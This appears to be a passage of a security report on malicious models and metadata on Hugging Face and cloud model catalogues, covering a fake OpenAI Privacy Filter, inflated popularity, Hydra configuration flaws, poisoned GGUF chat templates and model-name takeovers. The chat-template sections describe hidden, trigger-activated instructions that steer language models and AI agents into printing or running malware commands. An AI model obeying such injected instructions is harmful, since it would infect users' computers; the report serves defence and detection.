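The studies of Hugging Face give this argument some support. Siddiq and colleagues, Ali and Case, and Düzgün could examine its models in bulk because the files are public, and Hugging Face removed malicious models after outsiders reported them. Jiang and colleagues had much less success studying the security of gated and commercial hubs because they could not get access.

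But this is mostly an argument for letting everyone publish and inspect models, which Hugging Face could do without offering files for download before scanning them. It could accept uploads from anyone and keep each file private for the few minutes its existing scans take. That delay would not have stopped the fake Qwen2 model, which the scanners missed for three days, but it would protect people from malware the scanners recognise.

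## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, one of the top trending models on Hugging Face was a fake that installed password-stealing malware. Its creator had copied nearly all of the description from OpenAI's genuine model, so someone who reviewed only the description would have found little wrong with it.

### The genuine model and the copy

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to find and mask personal information in text. For example, it replaces a person's name with the label PRIVATE_PERSON. It also masks phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. The model is small enough to run on the user's own machine, so private text never has to leave it. OpenAI published it on Hugging Face and GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others copy and adapt it, even commercially. The model card is dated 22 April (OpenAI, 2026).

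The genuine model's full name is `openai/privacy-filter`, and the fake's was `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The part before the slash is the account, and the account's owner chooses the part after it, so two accounts can use the same model name.

According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake's model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The only difference was an instruction Open-OSS had added to download the repository and run a script, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS.

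On Windows, the script installed a program that collected saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message. The script also printed fake training output, and the function that fetched the malware was named as if it checked the files' integrity.

The malware was stored outside the repository. The script fetched its commands from a public website, so the attacker could change what victims installed without editing any file on Hugging Face or triggering a new scan.

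Visitors also ran the script by hand, which bypassed the protections that apply when a model is loaded. Neither the `trust_remote_code` setting nor storing the weights in safetensors affects a script that the user runs directly.

### Discovery and removal

HiddenLayer found the malicious code on the afternoon of 7 May and published the first version of its advisory while the page was still online. Hugging Face had removed the page by the next morning. In under 18 hours, the page had reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

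The strongest evidence of fakery concerns the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only 10 fitted neither pattern. Real people use names like these too, but a genuine group of users is unlikely to have so many of them. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, and nobody has published a count of victims.

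Some of the suspicious accounts also followed the account anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, two days after the date on OpenAI's model card. The repositories were named after well-known models, such as `DeepSeek-V4-Pro`, and each contained a script that did nearly the same thing as the fake Privacy Filter's and fetched its commands from the same web address. If somebody had noticed them in April, Hugging Face could have searched new uploads for that address and probably caught the fake Privacy Filter as it arrived. Searching for the script's digest would have failed because the attacker had altered the file slightly. Fadilpašić reports in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face also took down the related repositories.

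It is unclear who was responsible. HiddenLayer found that one of the servers had also distributed a program connected with an earlier attack on users of npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware in that attack is associated with Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. But HiddenLayer says only that the two campaigns may be linked, and a shared server is weak evidence because criminals can rent servers and tools from each other.

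Hugging Face's security team confirmed to HiddenLayer that the repository broke the hub's terms of service. Neither HiddenLayer nor the press reports mention any later change to the hub's upload review, download counter or trending list.

Hugging Face was still relying on outsiders' reports months later. In October 2026 the security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages on the hub's Spaces that imitated brands such as Microsoft and PayPal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. Aikido notified Hugging Face the same day, and all the pages were offline within two weeks, but 23 of them had been up for more than a year. The fake Privacy Filter may have lasted less than a day partly because its place on the trending list drew attention to it.

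### Which checks would have caught it

The table gives the likely result if Hugging Face had reviewed the record before listing the model, as AI-Builder's staff do. It then lists three checks that go beyond that review.

| Check | Likely result for the fake |
|---|---|
| Is the description complete? | Pass, because OpenAI wrote nearly all of it |
| Does the record name a licence? | Pass, if the copy kept OpenAI's Apache 2.0 licence |
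| Is the purpose clear and suitable for the hub? | Pass |
| Do the links work? | Pass, including the link to OpenAI's document |
| Does the account belong to the named developer? | Fail |
| Do the files match those in the developer's own repository? | Fail, because of the added scripts |
| Does the script do only what the model needs? | Fail |

A reviewer might even have preferred the fake to an honest student's model with a short description. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 66,909 models, found that popular models had longer model cards and more code examples than unpopular ones. An attacker can get both by copying a large company's model card.

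Checking the publisher's identity would have been the quickest way to catch the fake. A reviewer or visitor could have followed the link in OpenAI's announcement to the genuine repository and seen that it belonged to a different account. Visitors could also have looked for the verified badge that some organisations have.

A hub cannot reject every page that reuses text from elsewhere, because OpenAI's licence permits copies and developers often republish a model after adapting it or converting it for other software. For example, another Hugging Face account has a page with the same description as OpenAI's *privacy filter*, and there is no sign that it is malicious. But a script could flag any new page that closely matches one from another account, and staff could then ask the uploader to explain the connection. They would have far fewer pages to read than if they reviewed every upload.

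The added scripts were a stronger warning than the copied text. The genuine repository, OpenAI's *privacy-filter*, contains weights, configuration files and a signature, but no `loader.py` or `start.bat`. Its sample code loads the model in a few lines with Hugging Face's standard library, so Open-OSS had no honest reason to add its own code.

Anyone who knows Python could have recognized `loader.py` as malicious by reading it. The fake training code might have misled a hurried reader, but a program for masking names does not need to fetch a hidden command from an unrelated website and run it. Hugging Face's scanners mainly examine model files, so they could easily miss a malicious script like this.

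A test run might not have caught the malware. If Open-OSS had copied the weights too, a test like the BioImage Model Zoo's would have loaded them and received the right output without running the script, because such a test doesn't follow instructions written for people. Even a test that ran the script could have missed the theft, since the script failed on Linux and the malware checked for signs of a virtual machine. Monitoring the network would still have revealed the request to the outside website.

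Attackers have used similar copies on GitHub. Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that the security company Netskope found clones of popular AI projects with malware in a subfolder or altered links in the installation instructions. The clones' front pages looked authentic and still listed the original contributor. Help Net Security's *Threat actor impersonated hundreds of brands on GitHub to push infostealer malware* (2026) reports that another security company, Arctic Wolf, found 292 repositories that impersonated known brands, including Arctic Wolf itself.

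### What a download count measures

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, usually a small configuration file such as `config.json`. A request counts even if it asks only for details of the file without fetching its contents. A high download count therefore doesn't show that others have tried a model and found it sound, though people reasonably read it that way.

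A program can therefore raise the download count without downloading the model. To reach 244,000 in 18 hours, it would have to send about four requests a second, which an ordinary laptop can do. Inflating the count thus required very little effort, though this doesn't prove how the attacker did it.

Hugging Face may correct some download totals afterwards. In a 2026 forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users discuss all-time download counts that fell from one day to the next. Hugging Face might have been filtering out false requests, but the users could not tell from the public figures. A later correction would not have helped people who saw the fake at the top of the list on 7 May.

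Hugging Face uses a stricter rule for datasets. Its *Datasets Download Stats* says the hub counts everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download. Under that rule, one address could add about 216 downloads in 18 hours, so the attacker would have needed more than 1,100 addresses to reach 244,000. Criminals can get that many, but it takes more money and effort. The rule would also undercount downloads by universities and companies whose staff share an address.

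Organisations can pay Hugging Face for more detailed download records of their own models, which they can use to work out the number of separate downloaders. Visitors deciding whether to trust a model see only the total number of downloads.

Even an accurate count would include many requests that no person made, because downloads include automatic retrievals by other software, as Wu and colleagues note. A company that reinstalls the same model on its servers every night can add hundreds of downloads a month without anyone looking at the files again.

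### Likes and the trending list

Liking a model at least requires an account, but an attacker doesn't need many likes to make a model look popular. Wu and colleagues collected details of about 2.67 million models, then excluded those less than about six months old or smaller than 300 megabytes. Only 66,909 (7%) of the remaining 967,002 had two or more likes. The fake got 667 likes in a day, which made it look far more popular than nearly every other model on the hub.

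Comparing several measures of popularity would have made a user more confident in the fake Privacy Filter, which had high downloads, many likes and first place on the trending list. Test results wouldn't have helped either, because the published results for the genuine model were good. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) warns that automated systems and repeated requests can inflate downloads, and recommends considering them together with likes, trends and test results. This is sensible when nobody is cheating, because each measure adds some information. Among the models Wu and colleagues studied, downloads and likes had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order.

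Hugging Face does not seem to publish the formula for its trending list. When a user asked about it in the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the only answer was a guess that the formula was not public. The list presumably gives weight to recent activity, which favours new pages that few people have had time to examine. Inflated figures can also lift a page to the top of the list, where real people see it and click on it, so some of the 244,000 downloads may have come from real people.

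### JFrog's report on 3,501 promotional pages

In late November 2026, attackers faked popularity on a larger scale in a campaign of fake Roblox tools that JFrog traced to 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes how visitors went from a Space to one of 1,559 GitHub repositories, and from there to an outside page that offered the malware. The Spaces needed no AI models, because Hugging Face also lets users publish ordinary web pages as Spaces.

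The attackers faked popularity on GitHub, where they had registered 1,557 accounts in mid-November. These accounts gave one another's repositories about 340,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, which is an average of about 220 stars given per account. Someone who opened a repository a few days old would have seen around 200 stars, all from the same group.

On Hugging Face, the attackers used older accounts instead. Most of the 175 dated from 2025, and JFrog believes the attackers had hijacked some of them. A user who distrusted new accounts would therefore not have been suspicious.

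The outside download page also offered false reassurance. It displayed a badge claiming that 72 antivirus programs had found the file clean, but JFrog found no scan report behind it. The page also gave a digest, which matched the malicious file.

JFrog published its findings on 1 December. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* ("A new malicious repository every 30 seconds"), reports that Hugging Face had since blocked the pages, but that the removal of the latest GitHub repositories had not been confirmed. As in May, the number of victims is unknown. The 3,501 Spaces were advertisements, so their number does not show how many computers were infected.

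Removing the pages may not stop the campaign for long. After GitHub deleted about 500 repositories from an earlier wave, the attackers added a new one roughly every 30 seconds for 11 hours. According to TechRadar, JFrog's researchers think the attackers expect each batch to last only a few days and prepare its replacement in advance.

Other attackers have faked download figures as well as stars. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* described malicious tools with more than 44,000 recorded downloads on SourceForge, another site for sharing software. About 37,460 of these appeared to come from Android devices, although the tools ran only on Windows and macOS. The security company Check Point suggested that the attackers had used a large number of phones to raise the count. Some of the malware had also received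 favourable votes and comments on VirusTotal, which cautious users might have checked before running it.

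## Metadata that changes what software does: configuration files and chat templates

The fake Privacy Filter worked only if visitors ran a script that did not belong in the repository. An attacker may not need a script if the software that loads a model acts on the model's metadata. Most metadata, such as the licence or language, can mislead a person if it is wrong but does not change how the model runs. Configuration files and chat templates are exceptions. A configuration file specifies which parts of a network a library builds, and a chat template determines the text that a language model receives. A reviewer can easily mistake either for plain description.

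### Configuration values that name a function

Before a library can load a model's weights, it has to build the network they belong to, so many developers list the network's parts in a configuration file. A forecasting model's file might name the kind of probability distribution the model uses for its predictions and give a few settings. The library looks up the name and creates that part.

In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that three libraries used model metadata unsafely: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three passed names from the metadata to Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains, to create parts of a network. The Hydra function they used accepts the name of almost anything callable in Python and calls it with values from the same file. An attacker could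 replace the name of a network part with the name of a function that runs text as code. Pickle has the same weakness, but here the dangerous file contained only names and settings.

Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files, and the format worked as intended, since reading a file produced only numbers and text. The danger arose when the libraries passed some of that text to Hydra. FlexTok could also take its configuration from the safetensors header. It decoded the header text with a Python function that cannot run code, but then passed the result to a function that can.

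Refusing remote code would not have helped against these attacks either. That setting controls Python files in the model's repository, but the attacks used a library already on the user's computer.

### Reach, fixes and abuse

Popular models that use the three libraries had tens of millions of downloads in total, according to Unit 42. Judging by the table, nearly all of those downloads must have been for NeMo models.

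| Library | Models on Hugging Face in January 2026 | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | Over 700, including some of the hub's most popular | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce's own, with hundreds of thousands of downloads, and other people's adaptations | 31 July 2025 |
| FlexTok | EPFL's own, with tens of thousands of downloads | June 2025 |

The genuine models were harmless, so these download counts measure how widely people used the libraries, not how many people were in danger. An attacker would have had to publish an altered copy and persuade people to load it. Unit 42 thinks this would be easy, because developers constantly publish their own versions of popular models and an attacker could claim that the altered copy was an improvement.

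Unit 42 notified the developers in April 2025 and, as of December, had found no malicious models that exploited the flaws. Its parent company sells a product that detects such models, so it has a financial interest in the subject, but NVIDIA and Salesforce both acknowledged the flaws. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because NeMo's flaw had probably existed since 2020 and few people had reason to look for models that exploited it until Unit 42's report.

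All three libraries now use a list of permitted names. NeMo also looks up what each name refers to and checks that it is the kind of object the library expects, because a dangerous function can have several names in Python, some of which start with NeMo's own name. Hydra's developers instead used a list of forbidden names, which Unit 42 found trivial to evade. They warn users in the documentation not to rely on it.

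The fixes protect only people who update their software, so a researcher who keeps an old version of NeMo to repeat an experiment is still exposed. Hugging Face can't update its users' libraries, but it could show them what a configuration file would call, as it does for the imports in a pickle file. Unit 42 says the hub doesn't make this metadata easy to see, and doesn't flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe.

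More libraries may have the same flaw. In October 2025, Unit 42 identified over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Someone would have to read each library's code to see which values it passes to Hydra, because using Hydra is not a flaw in itself.

### GGUF files and chat templates

People who run language models on their own computers, with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama, often use GGUF files. A single GGUF file holds the metadata, the weights and a list of the arrays. In *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Faisal (2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face.

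The metadata usually includes a chat template. A language model receives one text and continues it, so the program running the model must combine a conversation's messages and mark who wrote each one. If a user types "How do I boil an egg?", the template puts a marker before the question to show that the user is speaking, another after it to end the user's turn, and a third where the model's answer should begin. Different models learn different markers in training, so developers supply a template with each model.

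The chat template is a small program in Jinja2, a language for filling in text. It can contain conditions and loops, which developers need for long conversations or for models that use tools. It can also add text that the user never wrote, such as an instruction to recommend a certain brand of eggs. The model receives this instruction along with the user's question, but the chat window shows only the question.

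Pillar Security (2025), a company that sells AI security products, warned of this kind of attack in July 2025. Its researchers showed that a template could be written to add its instructions only when the user typed certain words. They also found that an attacker could make a model's page display a harmless template while the downloaded file contained a different one. A reviewer who checked only the page would therefore miss the template that users actually ran.

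Pillar Security had told Hugging Face and LM Studio about the problem in June. Both companies indicated that they did not consider it a direct flaw in their platforms and that vetting models was up to users. This position has some merit, because an attacker can also train the weights to produce harmful answers, and no hub claims to detect that reliably.

However, templates, unlike weights, are readable by anyone who knows Jinja2. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* makes this argument and reports that in January 2026 Hugging Face had more than 180,000 quantized models, whose weights are stored with less precision to save space. Only about 2,600 of them included distinct templates. If reading one took ten minutes, one person could read them all in about eleven weeks. The hub could then keep a digest of each approved template and send staff only the new ones.

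### The malicious models of November 2026

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the five malicious repositories found in the scan of Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. All five held GGUF models and came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. By the next day, they had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times.

Mir2k offered two "uncensored" language models, a common label for models altered to refuse fewer requests. In each file, the attacker had added a Windows program after the weights. A GGUF file's header records where the weights are, and the programs that run models ignore anything after them, so the models worked normally. The template included an instruction for the model to start every answer with a command. If a user ran the command, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

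The hidden program was a trojan that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and webcam images, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

The three timdedid models were identical and contained no hidden program. Their template targeted AI agents, programs that let a language model take actions such as running commands. When the user's message contained a common English phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it would have done.

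The Mir2k models are better documented than the other group. The following dates come from Faisal, from KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* ("Trojan in GGUF models on Hugging Face", 2026), and from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon |
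| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models that already contain the trojan but have harmless templates |
| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories |

### Whether loading a model was enough

Some accounts of the attack are easy to misread. ThreatRoundup begins by saying the attackers rigged the models to infect people who ran them, but explains further down that loading the files does nothing.

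Düzgün's description of the Mir2k models shows that neither loading one nor chatting with it would infect a computer, because the user also had to copy the command and run it. The software that runs a model never reads the trojan, and common programs process the template in a restricted environment where it cannot give commands to the operating system. The template can only change the text that the model receives.

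An agent with permission to run commands might have carried out timdedid's instruction without the user pasting anything. As KIberblick points out, the attack would still fail if the model did not follow the instruction or the agent was not allowed to run the command.

According to JFrog, just loading a GGUF file in old versions of llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, could run malicious Python code from the file's template. The library's developers have fixed this flaw, which JFrog describes as the only publicly known case of its kind.

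In the Mir2k files, only the templates were harmless at first. Someone who downloaded a model on 24 November still received the trojan, but not the instruction that would have made the model print the command. Press reports also differ on this point. The Hong Kong journalist 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* ("Free local AI hides a deadly trojan"), writes that the files were clean at first and that the attacker waited for enough people to download them before setting the trap.

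The download figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people the attack reached. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and some of these happened before the templates changed. According to Faisal, the total had risen to 2,807 by 28 November. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

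### Five among 3.27 million

Of the 3,273,389 repositories Düzgün covered, five were malicious, or about one in 650,000. That rate understates the danger to people who use GGUF files, because most of the repositories have no GGUF file and so could not have contained this attack in full. Among the 226,310 that do have one, the rate was about one in 45,000. Models in other formats can also have a poisoned template, but there were far fewer templates than repositories. Düzgün analysed 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup.

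Either way, the five are a very small share of GGUF models. But people don't choose models at random, and both accounts used words such as "uncensored" and "cyber" that some users search for. The five models had thousands of downloads within a week of the first upload.

The scan also covered only what was online on one day. All five models were less than a week old, so a scan ten days earlier would have found none of them. Similar models may have been uploaded and removed before then, though Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a hidden program with a template changed later. The scan was also limited to particular signs, in templates and after the weights.

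Hugging Face's checks were poorly suited to these files. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag them. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, says the hub's malware scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes. One of Mir2k's models was described as having 9 billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight.

A much simpler check would have found the trojan. A script can calculate from a GGUF file's header where the weights end and compare that position with the file's length. One of the Mir2k files was about 12 megabytes too long. The other had less extra data because the attacker had compressed the trojan. Software that reads safetensors files already makes this comparison and rejects any file with extra data.

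### What a format check leaves out

Format validation can find faults like the trojan's extra length, but not the altered metadata. A script that validated a Uni2TS model's configuration would confirm that the file was valid JSON, that the required fields were present, and that each name was a string. A malicious name would pass all of these tests. Mir2k's template would also have passed a check for valid Jinja2, since adding a sentence to a conversation is normal for a template.

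Confirming that metadata is present and well formed therefore does not show what it makes software do. For a configuration file, someone has to find out how the library uses each value, or limit the values to a list of known parts, as NeMo's developers now do. A hub could keep such a list for each popular library, but would have to update it whenever the library gained a new part.

To check a template, the hub could run a short test conversation through it and inspect the output. For the message "Hello", the output should contain that word, the model's markers and perhaps a standard greeting or a list of tools. This test would have exposed Mir2k's final templates, which added their instruction to every conversation. It would probably have missed timdedid's, because "Hello" does not contain the phrase that triggered the instruction. A person reading timdedid's template would have seen both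 the phrase and the instruction, so the hub would also need people to read the templates.

### When the same publisher changes the model

Mir2k did not have to steal an account or take over a name, because the owner of the repositories uploaded harmless templates and replaced them with malicious ones two to four days later. A reviewer who read both templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but anyone who relied on that review on 27 November would have downloaded the malicious versions.

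The attacker may have planned this delay to get past early checks. The templates may also have been unfinished, since the first malicious ones looked for the model file in one fixed folder and the second pair, nine hours later, searched much more widely. The delay limited the attack's reach, because changing a file on the hub does not change copies that people have already downloaded.

Approving one version of a model does not show that the next is safe, even if it comes from the same publisher. Hugging Face scans every new commit, which is the right time to check, but its scanners did not detect this attack. A hub could also show users what has changed. An update that changes only the template, and not the weights, is unusual enough to mention on the model's page, and a visitor who saw the old and new templates side by side would have noticed the added command.

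The time between a check and a harmful change can be much shorter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes a flaw in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The library made two requests when it fetched a model. After the first, it checked the configuration for remote code that the user had not allowed, but it loaded the code only after the second. An attacker who changed the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the requests could get code past the check. Zafran Security, which found the flaw, noted that the owner of a popular repository could make the change briefly, reverse it and still catch some users by chance. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May 2026.

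A digest reveals such a change only if it covers the file that changed. In a GGUF model, the template and weights share one file, so a new template changes the file's digest even if the weights stay the same. A safetensors model normally keeps its template in a separate file, so a digest of the weights alone, like the one MindSpore Hub requires, would still match after somebody rewrote the template. A commit identifier covers both files.

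A digest can also help trace a file already known to be malicious. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the five repositories, KIberblick found a timdedid model in Ollama's public library, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick could identify the model without downloading it because the SHA-256 digest that Ollama listed matched the one Düzgün had published.

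## Model names taken over by new owners

Mir2k changed files in repositories it had owned from the start. A stranger can also replace a model by taking over its name, without stealing a password or touching the original files. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how this could happen on Hugging Face and how it endangered users of Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues. Both researchers work at Unit 42, which also reported the Hydra flaws.

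The fake Privacy Filter had a different account name from OpenAI's, so a careful reader could have spotted it. In a namespace takeover, the user types the correct name and the catalogue's record stays the same, but the files come from someone else.

### How a name becomes free

Two Hugging Face accounts cannot have the same name at the same time, so a full model name such as `anna/cat-finder` leads to only one model. Developers write this name into their programs, and Hugging Face's software fetches the latest files under that name unless the developer has pinned a version.

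Suppose Anna deletes her account. Her models disappear, and any program that loads `anna/cat-finder` stops with a "not found" error. Saraf and Balassiano found that Hugging Face then made the name `anna` available again. A stranger could register it and upload a model called `cat-finder`. The broken programs would start working again with the stranger's files, and a developer who had noticed the error might not investigate why it stopped.

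The takeover is harder to notice if Anna transfers the model first. Suppose a company buys her business and she moves the model to `bigcats/cat-finder`. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one so existing programs keep working. If Anna then deletes her account and a stranger registers `anna` and creates a new `cat-finder`, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect. Programs that use the old name never fail, so their developers have no reason to check which model they are loading.

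According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a person moving a model from one organisation to another needs admin rights in the first and at least write permission in the second. These rules don't cover who may register the old name later.

Hugging Face intended new repositories to take priority over redirects. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, patrickramos complained that links to a new repository led to an old one, and someone replied to announce a change that should fix the problem. Giving new repositories priority helps people who reuse their own names. GitHub's redirects also stop working when an owner reuses an old name, and GitHub's *Renaming a repository* advises against reusing names this way.

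The security company Legit Security found the same weakness in renamed accounts in 2023. According to its *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*, the company's researchers collected old model names from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, and tried each one on Hugging Face. If a name redirected, they checked whether the account behind it had been renamed. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, because the archive had missed some pages.

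One of these accounts was `ai-forever`, whose former name, `sberbank-ai`, was free to register. Its models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

Similar attacks on code repositories are even older. Garrett Calpouzos of the security company Sonatype calls the problem "repo-jacking by another name" in Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*.

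### Takeovers inside Google's and Microsoft's catalogues

Vertex AI was Google's cloud platform for building and running models. Its catalogue, Model Garden, included models from Hugging Face that customers could run on Google's machines with a few clicks. A green check mark meant Google had verified that the model would run there. Saraf and Balassiano compared the catalogue with the accounts on Hugging Face and found several verified models whose authors' accounts no longer existed.

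The researchers registered one of the missing author names, created a model with the expected name and added code that opened a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model from its existing entry, they gained access to the container where it ran. Google had limited the container's access to the rest of its cloud, but an attacker could presumably still have read what users sent to the model and changed its answers.

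The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers got the permissions of the customer's endpoint, the service that receives requests for the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from both models after the tests.

A more thorough review of the original models would not have prevented this, because Google tied its approval to a name, as AI-Builder ties its approval to a tag. Anyone could register the name, though, while moving a tag requires access to the owner's registry account.

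Customers of these catalogues were also less likely than visitors to Hugging Face to notice a takeover. The researchers' replacement model had no likes, which might have made a visitor suspicious, but customers could deploy it from Google's catalogue without opening its Hugging Face page.

Saraf and Balassiano do not give exact numbers for either catalogue. They also found several vulnerable models on Kaggle, which lists thousands of models from Hugging Face. They found thousands of GitHub projects, some well known, that referred to names a stranger could register. Some of these names were default settings, so a user could load such a model without choosing it.

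The GitHub figure counts projects, not names or victims. Many projects may refer to the same few models, and some may have no users left. The researchers demonstrated the attack themselves and don't describe any case of criminals using it.

### Reserving old names

The hub can fix this most directly by stopping strangers from registering old names. This protects everyone who relies on those names, including people who run old programs that nobody maintains. A program that tries to download a deleted model would keep failing, and one that tries to download a transferred model would still reach it under its new owner.

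Reserving every name forever would disadvantage people with a good claim to a name that someone else has used. *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?* (Kastner, 2025) describes how members of Debian, which develops a free operating system, noticed an organisation with their project's name on Hugging Face. Hugging Face transferred the name to them on request. A hub that never released names would need staff to judge such requests.

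A narrower rule would avoid most of these disputes. The hub could let a new owner have the name `anna` but block `anna/cat-finder` and every other model name the previous owner had used. It would have to keep a list of old names, which takes very little storage.

Hugging Face told Legit Security in 2023 that it already had a mechanism for popular names. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, it automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and datasets. The mechanism had missed `sberbank-ai`, which Hugging Face then blocked by hand. Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, doubted that Hugging Face could keep up by retiring less popular names manually. The takeovers that Saraf and Balassiano reported two years later suggest that he was right.

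Reserving account names would not protect every address on the hub either. Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face makes a Space's web address by replacing the slash in its name with a hyphen. Account names can also contain hyphens, so the addresses of the Spaces `anna/cat-finder` and `anna-cat/finder` would both contain `anna-cat-finder`. If Anna deleted her Space, the owner of `anna-cat` could take over the address, and a website that still embedded her Space would show that owner's program.

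A change of owner can also put the new owner at risk. Gu and colleagues found that access tokens for a Space stayed valid after it changed owners, so someone who had created tokens before the change could still access it.

### Copying the model or recording its digest

A catalogue's operator can also solve the problem without the hub's help by copying the model when approving it and giving customers only that copy. Customers then get the files that the operator checked, whatever happens to the name on Hugging Face. The model also stays available if its author deletes the original.

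A copy of a language model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the operator may need a copy in each region where it offers the model. The operator also needs a licence that permits redistribution. Customers don't get the author's corrections until the operator copies the model again, and if the original turns out to be malicious, the operator has to remove the copy too.

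Users can pin each model to a recorded digest or commit identifier, which takes almost no storage. If a stranger took over the model's name, the new repository would not contain the recorded commit, so the download would fail. Legit Security reports that Hugging Face officially advises users to pin a version for this reason.

With pinning, a failed download can interrupt a customer's service. The operator also has to approve each new version and record its identifier, though a catalogue that stores copies requires the same step. Neither method helps if the takeover happened before approval, because the operator would then copy or pin the new owner's files.

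### What the three companies use in 2026

| Company | Reserves old names | Stores a copy at approval | Records a digest or commit at approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Retired some popular names in 2023, but the current rule is unclear | Does not apply, because it hosts the originals | No approval step, but users can pin a commit |
| Google | Does not control the names | None documented for Hugging Face models | None documented |
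| Microsoft | Does not control the names | Yes, for a new collection in preview | None documented |

Hugging Face's current policy on old names is hard to establish. In *How to change your username*, a forum thread from July 2026, a user searched the company's public documentation but could not find whether it keeps an organisation's old name as a redirect after a rename, or for how long. The user also says that authors normally have to contact support to rename or delete a model that has a DOI, a permanent identifier for citations. This may protect some research models, but only if their authors have asked for a DOI.

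Google responded to Unit 42's report of February 2025 with a daily search for models whose author accounts no longer exist. It marks them "verification unsuccessful" and prevents customers from deploying them. This takes little effort and works well if nobody registers the old name before the next search. But suppose Anna deletes her account at noon, a stranger registers the name at 6 p.m., and Google searches at midnight. A search that only checks whether the account exists will find nothing wrong. It could also miss a transferred model, because the old name still leads to a working page.

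Vertex AI's features became part of Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*, but Model Garden remains. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Use models in Model Garden* still identifies Hugging Face models by author and name, without specifying a commit.

Google relies on Hugging Face for most of its security checks on these models. Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face models* explains that Google adds the latest popular models automatically and consults Hugging Face's malware scanner every day. Google has tested "supported" models and can deploy them, but it doesn't guarantee that they are free of malicious code. According to Google Cloud's *Explore models*, Google blocks models that the scans find unsafe, but customers can still deploy those marked as suspicious.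 A takeover that these scanners detect would therefore probably not last long, but they have missed reverse shells before.

Customers can also limit their staff to a list of models they have vetted themselves. But if the list identifies models only by name, it would not block a model whose name has been taken over either.

Microsoft has changed its approach more than Google has. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, a public forum post from March 2025, Microsoft employee Ng (2025) asked whether the platform fetched models from their source at deployment or kept its own copies. Two months later, Microsoft (2025) announced that customers could deploy over ten thousand Hugging Face models and that it would host "certain model weights" on Azure.

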